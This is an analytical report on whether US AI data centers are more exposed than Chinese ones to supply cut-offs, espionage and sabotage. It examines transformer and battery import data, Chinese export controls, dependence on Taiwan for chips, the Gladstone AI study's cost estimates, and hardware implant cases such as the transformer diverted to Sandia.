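# Unequal exposure of US and Chinese AI infrastructure to supply cut-offs, espionage and sabotage

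## What an AI data center depends on, and what unequal exposure means

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses AI chips and the power, cooling and network equipment that keeps them running. Companies train AI models there and run them for customers. The United States has more large sites than any other country in the database of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing. But some of the equipment in those sites is made in China, and Chinese intelligence services have broken into American networks and companies. Some analysts conclude that the United States has more to lose than China if the two countries begin to interfere with each other's AI projects. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Jeremie and Edouard Harris, 2025), a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI, is the main statement of that view. Whether that view is right depends on which parts of a site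 a rival could reach and how long the site would then be idle.

### From the substation to the chip

According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's campus in Texas, costs $32 billion and needs enough electricity for the population of Seattle, which uses about one gigawatt on average.

A site that draws more than 100 megawatts generally takes its power from the high-voltage transmission network (Mohammadi, Wang et al., *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers*, 2026). A large, built-to-order transformer at the substation steps the voltage down, and smaller transformers on the campus reduce it to about 480 volts. If the substation transformer fails and there is no spare, the campus loses grid power, and a replacement can take a long time to arrive. Average lead times for large transformers and power cables roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024,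 according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong et al., 2026). Some finished data centers remain unconnected because they lack this equipment. A site with its own power plant depends less on the grid, and the plan for Abilene was to start on gas turbines and connect to the grid later.

Next comes the switchgear, the breakers and switches that send power to each hall and cut off faulty circuits. If it fails, a fault in one circuit can spread and shut down otherwise working halls.

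Backup batteries, known as an uninterruptible power supply, supply power from the moment the grid fails until the generators, which are usually diesel, start. Without the batteries, even a short dip in voltage can crash the servers and send a training run back to its last saved copy. Plans for one of the data centers that Amazon is building for Anthropic include 238 generators. US air-pollution rules impose heavier permit requirements above 100 tons of pollutants a year, and Epoch AI notes that generators at gigawatt scale could reach that threshold within hours. Diesel will therefore keep a site running through a storm, but hardly for the months it may take to replace a transformer. Power problems remain the leading cause of serious outages in the Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026).

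Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. One common AI server rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 AI chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary rack. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and chillers or cooling towers release it outdoors. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers run much of the power and cooling machinery. A controller can stop a pump that is in working order, and if cooling fails, the chips have to slow down or shut off.

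Accidents have already shown that a single cooling fault can interrupt the services that depend on a data center. In May 2026, temperatures at an Amazon data center in northern Virginia rose so fast that the site lost power and customers such as the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase lost service, according to CNA's *Amazon cloud outage at North Virginia data center largely resolved*. Six months earlier, a cooling failure at data centers run by CyrusOne caused one of the derivatives exchange CME Group's longest outages in years.

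The servers hold the AI chips that do the calculations, along with memory and storage. Each server board also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small chip that monitors and controls the server even when the server is off. The operator loses a little capacity if one AI chip fails, but staff lose remote control of the machines if the BMCs fail. An intruder who takes over the BMCs gains that control.

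Network links let thousands of chips work as one machine. During training the chips constantly exchange results, so a failure in the links between racks leaves expensive hardware idle. Fiber cables connect the site to the outside world. If somebody cuts them, the chips can still compute, but customers cannot reach the model.

How bad a failure is therefore depends on how much of the site stops, how long the replacement takes, and what kind of work the site does. After the Virginia failure, Amazon moved most services to other buildings. A company that trains its largest model on a single campus cannot move that work as easily, unless it has kept a second cluster of similar size free.

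### Withholding, tampering and intrusion

Exposure, in this debate, means how much harm a rival could do to a country's AI infrastructure. Supply cut-offs, espionage and sabotage each call for different evidence and a different remedy, though people often conflate them.

A country has a supply dependence when it needs goods that a rival makes or can cut off. If shipments stop, the harm comes slowly, because a data center that already has its transformers keeps running. Sites under construction or in need of repair suffer. A supplier can also cut shipments without announcing it. Harris and Harris expect waiting times for Chinese generators and transformers to lengthen without explanation as China keeps the parts for its own projects, while buyers blame high demand. That prediction is hard to test, because demand is in fact high and waiting times were already growing.

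A supplier can also deliver on time but tamper with the product. A doctored BMC, for instance, might pass information to an outsider or shut its server down on command. Such tampering can harm sites that are already running. Where a part was made shows only that someone had the opportunity to tamper with it. An investigator has to find the altered part to show tampering, and work out how someone would activate it to judge the danger. The maker doesn't have to be Chinese or a willing accomplice. Among BMC suppliers, Harris and Harris worry most about ASPEED, a Taiwanese company that they expect Chinese intelligence to infiltrate.

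Finally, an intelligence service can get inside by other means, such as a stolen password, a flaw in widely used software, or an employee who agrees to help. Lasting secret access of this kind is called penetration, and even a data center built entirely from American components would be vulnerable to it.

A remedy for one of these dangers does not carry over to the others. Stockpiling spare transformers helps against an embargo but not against a spy among the staff, whom better vetting may catch. Inspection might find an altered component, but Brackett (2026) points out in *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, that there is no real agreement on the criteria for calling AI infrastructure trusted.

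A rival could also combine these methods. Saboteurs might destroy a component that only Chinese factories make, and China might then delay the replacement. Billy Perrigo describes this possibility in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, his TIME article on the Gladstone study. Dependence on Chinese suppliers would then prolong an otherwise short outage.

### Spying, sabotage and deterrence

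Espionage is taking information, and sabotage is doing damage. If a spy copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, the original still works and its owner may never notice. Destroying a data center's chillers stops its work. The same access can often be used for espionage or sabotage, since whoever controls a server can copy from it or switch it off.

Harris and Harris argue that sabotage can also make theft easier. If a rival wrecks the very secure data center where a developer keeps its model, the developer must stop work or move to a less secure site, where the model is easier to steal. They conclude that in a race, nobody can protect the weights without also protecting the building. They add that the argument does not apply if neither country is racing, because a developer can then lock the weights away and wait.

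There are two basic ways to deter a rival, or persuade it not to act. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, so it depends on attribution, which means identifying the attacker with enough confidence to respond. Harris and Harris recommend defenses strong enough that an attacker could not bring down a major site without revealing who was responsible, since only then is a threat to retaliate credible. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, which gives an attacker less reason to try even if no one would ever identify it. For example, a former special forces operator told Harris and Harris that simple, cheap additions to a data center would block the lowest-cost versions of one physical attack.

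The asymmetry claim is that China can withhold or alter parts that American AI data centers need, and that its intelligence services already have access to American networks and AI companies, while the United States has no equal leverage over China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, puts forward Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a condition in which rivals hold back from a bid for superintelligence because each expects the other to sabotage it. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Those who make the asymmetry claim, above all the Harris brothers, reply that threats of mutual sabotage cannot keep the peace while one side is so much more vulnerable, and that the United States must repair its own weaknesses first.

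### The Gladstone study as evidence

Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on the security implications of AI, published its study in April 2025 after twelve months of work. It interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, researchers and executives at AI companies, and people who design and build data centers. In November 2024, Gladstone joined a team of former special forces operators and intelligence professionals on a visit to a working data center to look for ways to attack it. The published text has many redactions, which vary in length to keep readers from guessing the missing words. Gladstone told the journalist Perrigo that an unredacted version had circulated in the White House, which did not respond to his request for comment.

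A study like this is useful for collecting expert judgment. People who have planned attacks professionally notice things that a building's owner may overlook, such as who made the fire alarms. The passages on BMCs and on parts with no supplier outside China also give readers specific types of equipment to check against trade data, company filings or technical research.

Outsiders cannot check other claims, including the figure that attracted the most attention. One former operator said that a strike on a key component of the data center would cost less than $20,000. When asked how long repairs would take, the site's head of security answered, "A year? Six months at least." Harris and Harris conclude from these two remarks that $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of action for more than six months. Both speakers were well placed to judge, but the figure is still the opinion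 of two unnamed people. The text also omits the site, the component and the method, so a reader cannot tell whether the estimate allows for guards, spare parts or a second power feed. The people who supplied the details asked for this secrecy, which is sensible because the method might work.

The same caution applies to the statement that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI company. This is a judgment based partly on public cases and partly on unpublished conversations. The sources also differ in how much they knew. One former OpenAI researcher says the company does not care about the danger, but adds that he is guessing and has no direct knowledge of what its leaders think. OpenAI told Perrigo that the study's claims about its security appeared outdated. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank,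 was more sympathetic to the study's claims. He reasoned that criminal gangs had already gained access to Nvidia's intellectual property by hacking, and that Chinese intelligence is far more capable than any gang. His argument makes penetration more plausible but does not confirm any particular case.

The study offers less support for a comparison between the two countries, which needs evidence about both. The brothers inspected American companies' data centers and spoke to people with inside knowledge of those companies. This evidence can show that American sites are weak, but not that Chinese sites are stronger.

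### Two meanings of "asymmetric"

The word "asymmetric" makes this gap easy to miss. Perrigo uses "asymmetrical sabotage" to mean relatively cheap attacks that could disable a data center for months. Harris and Harris use the word in the same sense when they compare a $30,000 attack with a $2 billion building. They estimate that the fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, which makes defense more expensive than attack, perhaps by ten times, but is still less than a thousandth of the cost of the site.

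Chinese data centers are probably as vulnerable to cheap sabotage as those in Texas. Chinese AI chips also need transformers, pumps and chillers, and cooling equipment on this scale has to stand outdoors, where satellites can detect it. If cheap sabotage works against both countries, that strengthens the case for MAIM, which requires each side to be able to stop the other.

The claim at issue is instead that the United States is more exposed than China. The price of an attack does not settle this. The relevant evidence would be a difference between the two countries in what a rival can withhold, what it can tamper with, where it already has access, or how quickly the victim can repair the damage. Repair time matters to both meanings of unequal exposure. If Chinese factories make most of the parts, as Harris and Harris say, the same $20,000 attack might idle an American site for a year and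 a Chinese site for much less.

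## Equipment, materials and chips whose supply China could interrupt

How long a damaged site stays idle depends largely on where its owner can buy replacement parts. Harris and Harris say that China controls the industrial base that makes most of the critical parts. US import figures support this claim for batteries but contradict it for switchgear and finished servers. For transformers, whether the figures support it depends on their size.

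The United States imported $653 billion of data center equipment in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2020, according to *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* by the Coalition for Prosperous America, a lobby for US producers that favors tariffs. The coalition attributes nearly $580 billion of that to computing hardware, in which it includes servers, chips, network equipment, cooling and cables, and just over $70 billion to power equipment. China's share of the total fell from 41 percent in 2020 to 11 percent in 2025.

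### What the import figures count

| Category | US imports, 2025 | China's share, 2020 | China's share, 2025 | Other large suppliers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $253 billion | 51% | 4% | Mexico 36%, Taiwan 34%, Vietnam 14% |
| Transformers | $35.4 billion | 27% | 10% | Mexico 18%, Thailand 9%, Japan 7% |
| Switchgear | $21.7 billion | 14% | 6% | Mexico 40%, Canada 9%, Germany 6% |
| Lithium-ion batteries | about $20 billion | 44% | 59% | China is the main supplier |

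The coalition uses US Census Bureau trade data and names the tariff codes for the power equipment, so readers can check those totals. But the transformer code also covers power supplies and chargers, the battery code includes car batteries, and "servers" covers all automatic data processing machines, including laptops. The $653 billion therefore overstates what data centers bought, and part of the fall in China's share of "servers" may come from laptop makers moving production out of China.

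The coalition also gives two figures for transformers, $30 billion in one passage and $35.4 billion in another. With the larger figure, the categories add up to about $658 billion. Because the coalition wants protection for American factories, it has reason to stress dependence on imports, but a collapse in China's share also helps it argue that tariffs work.

On these figures, Chinese power equipment came to nearly $17 billion in 2025, and about $12 billion of that was batteries.

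### Transformers, switchgear and generators

China's 10 percent share of the whole category is a poor guide to its share of the transformers that feed large campuses, because the category also includes very different products such as chargers. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, estimated that imports would make up 80 percent of the US supply of power transformers in 2025 and half the supply of the smaller distribution transformers.

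It is less clear how many of the large transformers are Chinese. The coalition quotes a Wood Mackenzie count of more than 8,000 high-power transformers that US utilities imported from China in the first ten months of 2025, up from fewer than 1,500 in all of 2022. That count must include units well below the largest size. A 2020 Commerce Department investigation found only scores of large Chinese power transformers among a decade of imports, according to Mint's *Trump Signs Order to Ban Some Foreign Energy Equipment From Grid*.

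In Wood Mackenzie's *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment*, analyst Ben Boucher says that utilities have largely avoided Chinese suppliers since an earlier US ban, but data centers have turned to them to shorten the wait for large transformers. He is referring to transformers of 100 megavolt-amperes or more, roughly what a 100-megawatt site needs, and the shortage is worst at that size. His account is the best evidence that China has leverage over AI sites in particular, though he gives no market share.

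Estimates of the wait for transformers vary widely. In the second quarter of 2025, power transformers took an average of 128 weeks to arrive, according to Wood Mackenzie figures cited by the law firm Foley & Lardner. Generator step-up transformers, which connect power plants to the grid, took 144 weeks. The Standard's *US AI expansion hit by power shortages* cites a Bloomberg report, based on data from the research firm Sightline Climate, that delivery can now take up to five years, compared with 24 to 30 months before 2020. These figures do not form one trend, because Wood Mackenzie's 128-week average is about 29 months, which is within Sightline's range for the years before 2020. The five-year figure is a maximum, and Wood Mackenzie and Sightline may be counting different sizes of transformer.

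If China refused to sell, a buyer would be delayed by the difference between the Chinese delivery date and the next best one. Other countries could fill part of the gap. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) lists planned factory expansions in the United States, Mexico and South Korea. But American factories have a bottleneck in the special steel used for transformer cores. Aroko's *The equipment wall*, a newsletter article and so a weaker source, says that effectively one US production line, in Butler, Pennsylvania, makes this steel, and that it cannot roll the widest sheets that the largest units need. Crusoe, the company building the Abilene campus, has refurbished transformers from closed power plants as a stopgap.

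The US government may cut off some of the same supply itself. On August 26, 2026, President Trump signed an order against foreign grid equipment that poses a security risk. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order Regarding Bulk Power System Equipment* (2026), the Energy Department has until December 24 to write rules on which countries, companies and equipment the order covers, and there is no immediate blanket ban. Wood Mackenzie expects the order to worsen the transformer shortage, but Boucher notes that nobody yet knows how its definition of bulk power applies to equipment serving data centers.

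Switchgear is a much smaller worry. China supplies 6 percent of US switchgear imports, and the average wait fell slightly to 44 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie. If China refused to sell finished switchgear, a few buyers would turn to Mexican, Canadian or German suppliers.

The coalition's count excludes generators. Harris and Harris list them among the goods that data centers buy from China but give no share. Some campuses use large gas turbines as their main power source, and the leading makers of these turbines are American, German and Japanese. Aroko reports that manufacturers have sold out their largest models into 2028 because only a handful of companies can forge the parts for the hottest section. A long wait for a turbine is therefore not evidence of Chinese control. Demand will probably keep growing. Bloomberg's *AI Power-Gear Spending in US Surging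 Up to $65 Billion* (2026) cites a Wood Mackenzie forecast that US data centers' spending on power-generation equipment could rise from $2.6 billion in 2025 to $65 billion in 2030.

### Batteries, cooling and servers

China's hold on supply is strongest in lithium-ion batteries. Its share of US battery imports peaked at 71 percent in 2023 and was still 59 percent in 2025. Most large storage systems use lithium iron phosphate batteries, which are cheaper than the main alternative and less prone to overheating. The coalition, citing the consultancy Benchmark Mineral Intelligence, says that China makes 99 percent of the world's cathode material for these batteries and more than 98 percent of the finished cells. American factories made no cells for storage systems in 2024 and supplied about a third of the domestic market by early 2026, but they still depend on Chinese cathode material, which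 no large producer makes outside China.

Even so, a cut-off would mostly affect sites that are not yet running. Developers install these batteries partly to get a grid connection sooner, by promising to draw less power when demand peaks. Without them, a new campus might have to wait longer for its connection or find more generators. Uninterruptible power supplies usually use lead-acid batteries instead, which meet about 90 percent of that demand in the United States, according to the coalition. Lead-acid batteries contain antimony, a metal whose export China has restricted.

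The coalition gives no separate share for cooling equipment. China accounts for 11 percent of all imports and, when servers and power equipment are excluded, roughly 13 percent of the rest, which is a mix of chips, network equipment, cooling and cables. Pumps and fans may depend on China more than that figure implies because of the magnets in their motors. *The Weakest Link*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that data center cooling uses specialized magnets containing rare earths, a group of 17 metals refined largely in China.

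The United States imports more than 95 percent of its servers, the vast majority of them now from Mexico, Taiwan, Vietnam and Thailand. China can therefore no longer cut off this supply by refusing to ship finished servers.

### Chinese parts in goods from other countries

Customs officials attribute the whole value of a product to one country, generally the last one where a factory substantially transformed it. A server assembled in Mexico counts as Mexican even if its fans, connectors and circuit boards came from China. The fall from 51 percent to 4 percent therefore shows where final assembly went, but not how much Chinese material is still inside.

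It is disputed whether some transformers the United States imports from Vietnam are really Chinese. Between 2020 and 2025, Chinese exports to Vietnam in the transformer category rose by $1.5 billion, and US imports from Vietnam in the same category rose by almost as much. The coalition sees this as a sign that Chinese goods are being relabeled to avoid tariffs, and wants an investigation. The similar increases are suggestive, but Vietnamese electronics factories also use Chinese power supplies, which fall under the same code, and some of the Chinese goods may have stayed in Vietnam. The increases match less closely for Thailand, where imports from China grew by $1.1 billion and exports to the United States by $2.5 billion. The coalition interprets this as a mixture of real Thai production and Chinese goods passing through.

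Vietnamese transformer exports would fall if Chinese shipments stopped, whether Vietnamese factories build the transformers or merely relabel them. The distinction therefore matters less for supply dependence than for customs inspection.

Mexican switchgear looks more independent of China. Over the whole period, China sent Mexico $0.46 billion of switchgear while Mexico sent the United States $41.5 billion, so Mexico cannot have been relabeling finished Chinese cabinets on a large scale. These figures exclude breakers, relays and electronics that Chinese suppliers may have sold to Mexican factories under other tariff codes. Harris and Harris say that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components, but they give no figure.

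China would find it hard to limit the effects of an indirect cut-off to the United States. If it stopped selling parts to Vietnamese or Mexican factories, it would also hurt those countries and their other customers. To target only American buyers, it would need to control what foreign manufacturers do with Chinese materials, and in 2025 it wrote a rule for that purpose.

### Export licenses for minerals

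China's most developed tool for withholding supply is the export license. Under the strictest version, a Chinese exporter must apply for approval case by case, and the commerce ministry can approve, refuse or delay the sale. The ministry can also ask who the final user is and what the material is for, so it can approve a car maker's order while blocking a weapons maker's.

China has introduced its export controls in stages. It restricted exports of gallium and germanium in 2023, in response to US chip controls, and in December 2024 it banned sales of both metals, antimony and some very hard industrial materials to the United States. In April 2025 it began to require export licenses for seven rare earths, and in October it added five more and extended the rules to some foreign goods. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, China suspended the 2024 ban and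 the October rules for a year. In November 2026 it extended both suspensions, but only by about two months.

| Measure | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 ban | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US; stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| April 2025 licensing | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
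| October 2025 expansion | Five more rare earths, processing technology, some battery and graphite materials, some foreign products with Chinese rare earths | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), which cites S&P Global, details the rare earth rules, as does *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Global Times, a state-owned newspaper, confirms in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) that the ban on sales to US military users never lapsed.

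China still requires export licenses for these metals despite suspending its ban, according to Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, quoted in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The White House said in November 2025 that China would issue general licenses for gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to end users in the United States and their suppliers, according to *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026) in the Brazilian magazine Exame.

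The new expiry dates fall close to January 10, 2027, when the wider trade truce ends, and Glaser thinks the timing is deliberate. The US government has announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. China could let either suspension lapse without drafting new rules.

China could harm data centers by cutting off materials they need only in small quantities. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, gives the example of germanium, which is used in the core of fiber-optic cables. A rack of AI chips can need dozens of times as much fiber as an ordinary rack. China controls about 79 percent of germanium production, and producers in the United States, Canada and Belgium are too small to replace Chinese supply quickly.

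Goujon and colleagues warn that restricted germanium supplies could stall construction, but they do not describe any project stalled for that reason. The ban ran for most of 2025, and US imports of data center equipment still reached $653 billion that year. Stockpiles and purchases through other countries may have softened the effect, and a longer ban could hurt more. This is at least some evidence that the United States can withstand a cut-off of about a year in these metals.

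Rare earths would be harder to replace. Dysprosium and terbium, two heavy rare earths, help high-performance magnets work in hot motors. China processed 99 percent of the world's heavy rare earths in 2023, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. A new rare earth mine outside China takes about eight years on average to start producing, according to an International Energy Agency estimate that Goujon and colleagues cite. The mine also needs a refinery to sell to, and most rare earth refineries are in China.

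The suspended October rules would reach further than any earlier ones. They would require a company anywhere in the world to get a Chinese license before shipping a magnet, or a product containing one, across a border if Chinese dysprosium or terbium made up as little as 0.1 percent of its content. Goujon and colleagues doubt that China could enforce this everywhere, but think that enforcing it against a few chosen companies might be enough to win concessions. The coalition complains that opaque licensing rules also stop foreign companies from building up safety stocks against a cut-off.

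### Could anyone detect a quiet delay?

In April 2025 Harris and Harris predicted that lead times would "lengthen mysteriously" as China diverted parts to its own data centers. They also expected buyers to blame high demand, so almost any delay would fit the prediction.

Events since then mostly point to excess demand. The biggest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*, citing Bloomberg, reports that close to half of the US data centers planned for the year face delay or cancellation, partly for lack of electrical parts. US demand for power transformers grew by 116 percent between 2019 and 2025, as estimated in Wood Mackenzie's *Transformer troubles*, and buyers now compete for production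 slots.

Prices show a similar pattern. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* reports a fourfold rise in manufacturers' margins on power transformers. Long waits also came before the prediction. The article that Harris and Harris cite for these waits, Chopra's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, covered delays to renewable energy projects.

Some evidence counts against diversion. Boucher says data centers use Chinese factories to get transformers sooner, which they would be unlikely to do if those factories were holding back American orders. According to the coalition, US utility executives who visited a Chinese transformer factory in January 2026 found that about half the units on the floor were going to the United States. Wood Mackenzie put the shortfall in power transformers at 30 percent in 2025 and 15 percent in 2026, so the shortage has eased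 if it measured both years the same way. Power Magazine also reports better supplies of distribution transformers, though large units still take more than two years to arrive.

The right records could help a buyer tell whether a delay came from excess demand or from Beijing holding goods back. Excess demand should lengthen waits at Mexican and Korean factories as well as Chinese ones, and a customer who pays more should be able to move up the queue. If Beijing were holding goods back, American orders would slip while the same Chinese factories kept delivering on time to Brazil or Germany, and paying more would not help. A delay that hit several Chinese suppliers in the same month, soon after a political dispute, would also be suspicious. Public lead-time figures are too coarse for these comparisons. Wood Mackenzie, for instance, sorts its benchmarks by type of transformer but not by voltage.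 A large data center company that orders from several countries probably has enough information to make the comparisons privately.

It is also unclear why China would choose secrecy. When it restricted minerals, it did so openly and used the restrictions to bargain. A hidden delay wins no concessions, because the victim does not know what to offer. It makes sense only if the aim is to slow American AI, and it would be expensive. BofA Global Research estimates cited by the coalition put Chinese manufacturers' margins on energy storage systems three to five times higher abroad than at home. Beijing might accept that cost if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence, the case Harris and Harris care about most. We cannot infer from normal deliveries in 2026 what would happen then.

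### Taiwan

AI chips are a different problem because China does not make the ones American companies want. Most come from factories in Taiwan, mainly those of the manufacturer TSMC. Taiwan also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory chips into a working AI accelerator. Moving server assembly to Mexico has not changed this dependence on Taiwan, since the Mexican plants still need the chips.

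To interrupt the supply of chips from Taiwan, China would have to coerce the island, for example by blockading it or by stopping and searching cargo ships. That would be a far graver step than withholding a license, because it could start a war and would hurt customers around the world. It would also hurt China, since the leading chip factories outside its borders make processors for Chinese phones and cars, as Goujon and colleagues note. The United States could therefore lose more from a cut-off of Taiwanese chips than from a cut-off of transformers, but China would find it much harder to cut off the chips without causing a major crisis.

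As with transformers, a chip cut-off would hold back growth, but existing sites would keep running. *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that American data centers will need the equivalent of 80 to 160 million Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, by 2030. The research had funding from OpenAI, which has an interest in large forecasts. Reaching that range would take growth of 72 to 96 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, one year without new chips would leave American companies with 51 to 58 percent of the chips they had planned to have.

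TSMC also has a factory in Arizona, but its wafer output is a poor measure of US independence from Taiwan. If those wafers have to cross the Pacific for packaging, a blockade would stop them along with chips made in Taiwan. CSIS therefore urges the United States to build up both chip fabrication and advanced packaging. In a crisis, the country could count on only as many finished accelerators as the slower of the two steps allowed.

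### The cost of the $20,000 attack

Replacement times also explain most of the damage in the best-known example from the Gladstone study, in which an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 puts a $2 billion data center out of action for at least six months. The owner's expensive equipment sits idle until the repair is finished but is not destroyed, so dividing $2 billion by $20,000 to get damage of 100,000 times the attack's cost overstates the loss.

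A simple way to price this is to assume that the site loses its value evenly over five years, a method that accountants call straight-line depreciation. The idle capital then costs

$2 billion × (months offline ÷ 60).

A six-month outage costs $200 million, roughly 7,000 to 10,000 times the price of the attack. The calculation for other repair times follows.

| Time offline | Cost of idle capital | Multiple of a $30,000 attack | Multiple of a $20,000 attack |
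|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $33 million | 1,100 | 1,700 |
| 6 months | $200 million | 6,700 | 10,000 |
| 12 months | $400 million | 13,000 | 20,000 |
| 128 weeks | $985 million | 33,000 | 49,000 |
| 5 years | $2 billion | 67,000 | 100,000 |

The multiple of 100,000 would be right only if the site stayed shut for its whole working life. The row for 128 weeks uses the average wait for a power transformer in 2025, but the study may refer to a different component.

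These figures are rough. Buildings last longer than five years, while AI chips may lose their value sooner. The sum leaves out lost sales, repair costs and the harm to a company whose next model arrives late, which could exceed the depreciation. It also assumes that the whole site stops and the owner cannot move the servers elsewhere.

The $20,000 covers one strike by attackers who already have the necessary parts and skills. It excludes scouting, failed attempts and the risk of retaliation. Perrigo reports that the Harris brothers learned of one attack on an AI data center component that, if successful, would have shut the site for months. If one attempt in four succeeded, the expected return on each would be a quarter of the figure in the table.

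Even with these corrections, the damage far exceeds the cost of the attack, and it grows with every month the owner waits for a replacement. Electrical equipment makes up less than a tenth of the cost of building a data center, according to the coalition, but the rest of the data center cannot run without it. An owner who could install a stored spare within a month would lose $33 million instead of $200 million. If the replacement had to come from China and Beijing withheld it for another six months, the owner would lose a further $200 million at no extra cost to the attacker.

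## Chinese-made components as a possible route for spying or sabotage

The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) says that American technology companies buy circuit boards, optical transceivers and, more recently, liquid cooling equipment from China. It warns that such parts could hide devices for surveillance or disruption, but cites no case of one that did. Harris and Harris go further and write that back-door electronics, which give an outsider a hidden way around a device's normal controls, "are known to have been installed" in Chinese-made transformers.

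### What has to go right for the attacker

A tampered part is useful to an attacker only if it passes inspection and ends up at a site worth attacking. The attacker also has to be able to trigger it or receive information from it, and the result has to be worth the risk of exposure.

A component can be altered in its design, in its firmware (the built-in software that runs the device) or through updates that the maker sends later. This is easiest with the maker's help, and Chinese law gives the state a way to demand that help. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, according to a complaint to the US energy regulator by Michael Mabee, a private citizen who researches grid security (Mabee, 2021, *Complaint of Michael Mabee and Petition to Order Mandatory Reliability Standards*). A spy on the maker's staff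 could also make the change, though this is harder if several people have to approve each new version. Many devices accept only updates that carry the maker's digital signature, which blocks altered updates from outsiders but not from the maker.

Refusing all updates would leave known flaws unrepaired. When the US communications regulator restricted foreign-made inverters in 2026, it still allowed software and firmware updates to models it had already authorized, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

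Next, the part has to pass inspection. Acceptance tests mainly check whether equipment works, and a well-made back door would not stop it from working. Finding one may require taking the device apart or studying its firmware line by line. The Energy Department recommends detailed firmware analysis for inverters, according to pv magazine India's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026). Harris and Harris think screening helps but is inadequate against a country that controls much of the supply chain. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defense is to control every component from the mine to installation. They redacted the tampering techniques behind their view, so outsiders cannot judge how often an inspector would miss such tampering.

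An attacker also needs the compromised part to reach a useful target. A large transformer is built to order, so its maker usually knows where it is going, while a chip maker may not know which server will contain a particular chip. Even if the transformer reaches the intended site, Conway, Lee and Shearer (2020) point out in *ICS Defense Use Case (DUC) # 7*, a study for the security training organization SANS Institute, that the attacker would need to know how the owner will connect its monitoring system. If the monitor only sends maintenance data over an office network, with no path to the controls, an implant in it cannot operate anything. Owners can therefore limit the damage by separating their networks, even if they never find the implant.

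The implant would also be hard to trigger. A timer might go off when conditions are wrong for the attack. If the device has to contact its controller, a defender who monitors outgoing traffic may notice. Conway and colleagues see little reason to plant hardware that needs such a connection, because an intruder who can use the network undetected could break in through it instead. In the destructive attacks on industrial equipment known when they wrote, the attackers delivered their tools remotely after long preparation. The group behind the 2016 attack on Ukraine's grid had probably been inside the utility for well over a year. Remote access also let attackers correct mistakes, which is difficult with hardware sealed inside a transformer. To block these remote routes, Conway and colleagues recommend network monitoring, stronger authentication for remote connections and regular searches for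 unknown wireless signals.

Finally, the operation has to be worth exposing. A single confirmed back door could cost a manufacturer its customers around the world, and China some of the influence it gets from supplying them. The risk grows with the number of altered units. According to trade data that Mabee collected, the United States imported 294 Chinese transformers with a capacity above 100 megavolt-amperes between 2008 and 2020. Suppose that every one contained the same implant, and that each had only a 1 percent chance of being caught. The chance that somebody would have found at least one is then

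1 − 0.99²⁹⁴ ≈ 95 percent.

The 1 percent figure is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that each inspection is independent. It is also of little use for judging the risk from a few altered units sent to chosen sites. The commercial risk would matter less to Beijing in a war, when the exports would probably have stopped anyway.

### The transformer at Sandia

The best-known American case began in September 2017, when the Western Area Power Administration (WAPA), a federal utility under the Energy Department, ordered a transformer for its Ault substation in Colorado. The 250-ton transformer, made by JiangSu HuaPeng Transformer (JSHP), cost nearly $3 million. JSHP shipped it from Shanghai to Houston in August 2019 and expected to move it to Ault by rail and install it there.

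Before the ship docked, WAPA told JSHP to cancel those plans and said it would not buy a warranty, which buyers of such equipment almost always want. WAPA then took the transformer to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. The fullest public account is VICE's *The Mysterious Case of the Missing 250-Ton Chinese Power Transformer*. WAPA had ordered the transformer and was itself part of the Energy Department, though other accounts, such as Transformer Technology's *U.S. seized a power transformer shipped from China* (2020), describe a seizure.

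The department wanted to search the transformer for suspected attack software, according to E&E News' *Trump's grid order blindsides electricity sector*. In April 2019, a department counterintelligence official had already pointed out the growing number of Chinese transformers. WAPA canceled the installation before the transformer landed, so it cannot have based that decision on anything Sandia later found inside. About a month after the diversion, WAPA signed a $6.1 million contract for equipment that included another transformer for Ault. According to public records, the work would be done in Croatia.

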